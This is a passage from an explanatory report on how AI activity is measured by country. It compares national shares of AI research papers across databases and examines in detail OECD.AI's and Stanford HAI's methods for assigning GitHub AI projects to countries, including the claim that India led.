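| 2010 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| 2015 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 23.2 | 8.2 |
| 2020 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 35.9 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 9.8 |

China's share rose from under 5% to nearly 36%, while the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% to under 25%. As with the themes in AIM, a share can fall even when output does not.

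The trend between the two end points is less certain. In Hung's figures, China was ahead of the United States from 2006 to 2016, and its share was almost twice as large in 2010. In the AI Index's analysis of MAG, however, China passed the United States in journal papers briefly in 2004 and again in 2017, and in conference papers only in 2019. Differences in the records, the types of paper included or the missing affiliations could all contribute to this discrepancy. The definition of AI is unlikely to be the main reason, since the OECD's definition produced similar trends in the same MAG data. China's peak around 2010 and its dip in 2015 may therefore partly reflect the database.

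The recent rise in China's share is better supported, because the AI Index also ranked China first by 2019 using separate data from Scopus. The 2024 drop in OpenAlex records cannot explain most of the rise, because China's share grew by 3.5 percentage points that year but had already grown by 5.5 points in 2022.

Hung downloaded the country shares in late 2025 and a second set of files, with citations, in early 2026. Hung warns that values for the same year can differ between downloads. The figures for 2025 are also provisional because OpenAlex had not yet indexed all of that year's papers. Anyone who quotes a number from these charts should therefore give the download date.

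The second set of files included the quality ratings. Hung calls the top category "high-impact" instead of "high quality" because citations measure attention. Among the countries compared, counting the EU as one, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers in 2025 and 38% of all papers. But if the published cut-offs apply literally, a paper from 2025 needed only one or two citations to qualify as high-impact.

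The average citation counts in the same files are less believable. For 2025, they are about 38 per Chinese paper and about 15 per American paper. If 2025 is the year of publication, the Chinese papers reached that average when the oldest of them were little more than a year old. Either the files define the year in some other way or the citation data contain an error.

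## Counting AI software projects by country

Much AI work produces software but no research paper. OECD.AI measures some of it with data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The charts count public repositories (projects) and split the credit for each one among countries according to who made its commits (recorded changes to its files). Researchers normally put their employer on a paper, but developers can use GitHub without revealing where they live. In 2025 the pipeline found a country for only a third of the contributions.

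### Finding the AI projects

GitHub selects the projects by topic, a label on a project's page, and updates the list every quarter. GitHub suggests topics automatically, but they count only once the project's owner has confirmed or changed them. According to *GitHub data*, the OECD's note on this source, a public project qualifies if it has one of 439 specialised topics or one of the three general topics "machine learning", "deep learning" and "artificial intelligence".

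The 439 topics come from *The State of the ML-universe* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2020), a study of how developers build AI software. It compared 700 repositories of AI tools and 4,524 of AI applications with 4,101 unrelated ones. The topics work well for finding projects whose owners label them carefully, but in February 2020 only about 5% of public repositories had any topic. Searching by topic therefore misses AI projects that were never labelled and includes student homework that was.

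OECD.AI then queries GitHub's public API for each project's owner, programming language and commits, including the author and time of each commit.

The first charts, from 2021, drew on more than 500,000 repositories and counted projects by programming language and for each of the 100 most common topics, but not by country. The OECD explained in *OECD.AI data from partners* that the charts dated each project by its creation but used its topics on the day of the query. If the owner of a weather website created in 2015 added a deep-learning forecast and the matching topic in 2020, the site would count as an AI project from 2015. If the owner deleted the project, the 2015 figure would no longer include it.

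The later country charts also use the creation date. If Brazilian developers start working in 2026 on a project from 2015, their commits raise Brazil's figure for 2015.

Each project counts as one and is divided among countries by their share of its commits, just as a paper is divided by its authors. A library with 10,000 commits therefore has the same weight as a homework exercise with three, so a country with many beginners can rank high. Within a project, a commit that corrects a typing error counts as much as one that adds a thousand lines of code.

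### From developer to country

The pipeline looks for a contributor's country in this order:

1. **Profile.** Developers can type anything into GitHub's location field, such as a suburb, a region or a joke. Mapbox, a mapping service, converts the recognisable entries into countries.
2. **Email address.** If the field is empty or unusable, the pipeline uses the ending of the email address, such as ".fr" for France.
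3. **Project owner.** If no other user has starred (bookmarked) or forked (copied) the project, the pipeline assumes that the owner did all the work and credits every commit to the owner's country.

The profile step uses the latest location available when the pipeline collects the data. If the pipeline also applies that location to older commits, it credits the United States with years of work that an engineer did in Bengaluru before moving to Seattle. The email step probably finds French developers more easily than American ones, because few Americans use ".us" addresses. Some endings are also misleading, such as ".ai", which officially belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla but which technology companies everywhere use. The OECD does not explain how it treats such addresses.

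The OECD tested the owner step on a representative sample of 10,000 repositories. Of those without stars or forks, 88% had only one contributor. Where there were several contributors, 98% of the contributions came from the owner's country. The step should therefore assign at most 2% of commits to the wrong country, and far fewer if most commits are in one-person projects. This is good evidence for the assumption, although the OECD could compare countries only for people whose location it knew. The step also can't be applied to a project whose owner has no known country.

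The appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, published by the Stanford institute HAI, describes an earlier version of the method with a different third step. If a contributor without a location worked on a project owned by a known organisation, the pipeline used the country of the organisation's headquarters, much as the observatory did in 2020 for papers from multinational companies. The OECD's current note on GitHub no longer includes this rule.

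### Contributions without a country

If all the steps fail, the pipeline divides the remaining commits among countries in the same proportions as the commits whose country is known. For example, if a project has four commits from India, two from the United States and four from unknown places, the pipeline assigns two-thirds of the unknown commits to India and one-third to the United States.

| Treatment of the four unknown commits | India | United States |
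|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the known ones (OECD.AI) | 4/6 (67%) | 2/6 (33%) |
| All from the United States | 4/10 (40%) | 6/10 (60%) |
| All from India | 8/10 (80%) | 2/10 (20%) |

OECD.AI's method puts India well ahead, but the United States would lead if all the developers whose locations are unknown were American. The method also requires at least one known location per project, and the OECD does not explain how it treats projects with none.

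In this example, 60% of the commits have a known origin. For public AI projects as a whole, the OECD could map only 33.1% of contributions in 2025. It also reports 55% for 2018 and 42% for 2023, but describes those figures as the share of *projects* with an identifiable location. The 2025 figure may therefore not be comparable with the earlier two, since a project can have a known location even if most of its commits do not.

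According to the older version of the note, the OECD had mapped 71.2% of contributions as of October 2021, which is inconsistent with a decline from 55% in 2018 to 42% in 2023. The headquarters rule could explain part of the difference. Both versions report a decline, so it is fairly certain that coverage fell, but not by how much. The OECD suggests that people may be slow to report their location. If so, coverage of recent years should improve later, but the OECD has not published evidence that it does.

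With 33.1% coverage, a country that made 30% of the contributions with a known location could have made anywhere from about 10% to 77% of the total. The extremes are unlikely, but a modest difference in how often developers reveal their location could reverse the order of two countries with similar shares. A false trend can also appear if coverage falls faster in one country than in another, as with missing affiliations in the research charts.

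### The claim that India leads

The Hindu's *India tops AI projects in GitHub* reported that developers in India had contributed 24.2% of AI projects in 2022, compared with 17.3% for the European Union and the United Kingdom together and 14% for the United States. Analytics India Magazine called India's figure a key takeaway. Both outlets took the figure from Stanford's AI Index.

Stanford HAI got its country data on GitHub projects from OECD.AI, credited the observatory in the chart's source line and the appendix, and reprinted the OECD's method. India's 24.2% is thus a share of projects, divided among countries by commits and subject to gaps in location data. It does not mean that Indian developers wrote 24% of the world's public AI code.

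A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) dropped OECD.AI's country data, explaining that the method relied on self-reported locations and that its coverage was declining. GitHub now used IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to assign project owners to the country where they had been on the most days that year. India fell to second place and stayed there in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

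| AI Index edition | Year of data | India | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | 2022 | 24.2% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 2023 | 19.0% | 22.9% | 17.9% | 3.0% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 2024 | 19.9% | 23.4% | 19.2% | 2.1% |

"Europe" means the EU and the United Kingdom in the first two rows.

The American share appears to rise by nine percentage points, from 14.0% in 2022 to 22.9% in 2023, because the counting method changed. Stanford HAI wrote in the 2024 edition that the share had been falling steadily since 2016, so by the new method it must have been at least 22.9% in 2022.

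Better location data can explain only part of this difference, because GitHub also changed which projects it counted and how it assigned them to countries. It added generative AI keywords and projects that use common AI software such as PyTorch. The 2023 edition had 347,934 projects for 2022, while the growth rate in the 2024 edition implies about 1.1 million for that year. The new method also credits the owner's country, so a project with an American owner and mostly Indian contributors now counts as American. India's first place therefore depended on the method, but the later figures do not prove that 24.2% was wrong under the OECD's definition.

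The choice also matters for broader rankings. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators, including AI projects on GitHub and their stars. It takes both directly from GitHub and scales each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. If the lowest country had almost no projects, the shares in the 2024 edition would give the United States 100 points for projects and India 83, while the OECD.AI shares from the year before would give India 100 and the United States 58.

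### Stars and forks

OECD.AI lets users limit the charts to projects that have attracted attention. It measures a project's popularity by its stars and its impact by its forks. Users give a star with one click, as they would like a post on social media. A fork is a copy of a project, and it can be the start of a new product or one of 200 copies that a university class makes of an exercise. Older projects have had more time to collect both stars and forks, and the OECD does not describe any adjustment for age.

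India's position is much weaker when measured by stars. In the 2023 edition of the AI Index, projects with Indian owners had about 4% of all stars, compared with 33% for American projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that most repositories are personal or experimental and get little attention. Of about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, 206,880, or less than 4%, had at least ten stars. The United States had 31.7% of these and India 5.2%.

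OpenUK's *India AI Openness Report* (2025) has a similar result with a higher threshold. India ranks second as a contributor to AI projects but sixth in openly licensed AI repositories with more than 1,000 stars. OpenUK takes this gap as a sign of a large skilled workforce, which is plausible because Indian developers may do much of their work on popular projects owned by people or companies elsewhere. OECD.AI's filter can capture this work because it selects popular projects but still divides them among countries by commits.

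Counting commits is another way to give small projects less weight. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* that the United States made the most commits in 2025, with 1.06 billion, or about 22% of the world total. India was second with 446 million, or roughly 9%. These figures cover all kinds of software, so India's share of AI commits could be higher.

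### What public GitHub activity leaves out

The charts exclude private code, which leaves a serious gap in their coverage of commercial AI. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. A company can therefore be a leading AI developer while adding little to its country's total on GitHub.

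GitHub's data also leave out projects on domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese developers use. Others reach GitHub through a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. For this reason, the AI Index went back to self-reported locations for China and Hong Kong in 2026, but kept using IP addresses for everywhere else.

The effect is visible in China's share of stars, calculated from the totals in each edition. It was 15% with OECD.AI's data in 2023, 8% and 7% with IP addresses in the next two editions, and 13% in the 2026 edition, after the return to profiles. The comparison is not exact, because the 2026 edition counts stars only for projects with at least ten, but it suggests that IP addresses missed much of China's activity and that OECD.AI's use of profiles was the better choice for China despite its poor coverage.

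Public projects are also not always finished products. In *The Product Beyond the Model*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) searched more than half a million machine-learning projects on GitHub for complete products for end users and identified 262. They may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only about 0.5% of the projects. The rest can still be valuable, since they include software libraries that other developers build on, but a country's project count is a poor guide to how many usable AI products it makes.
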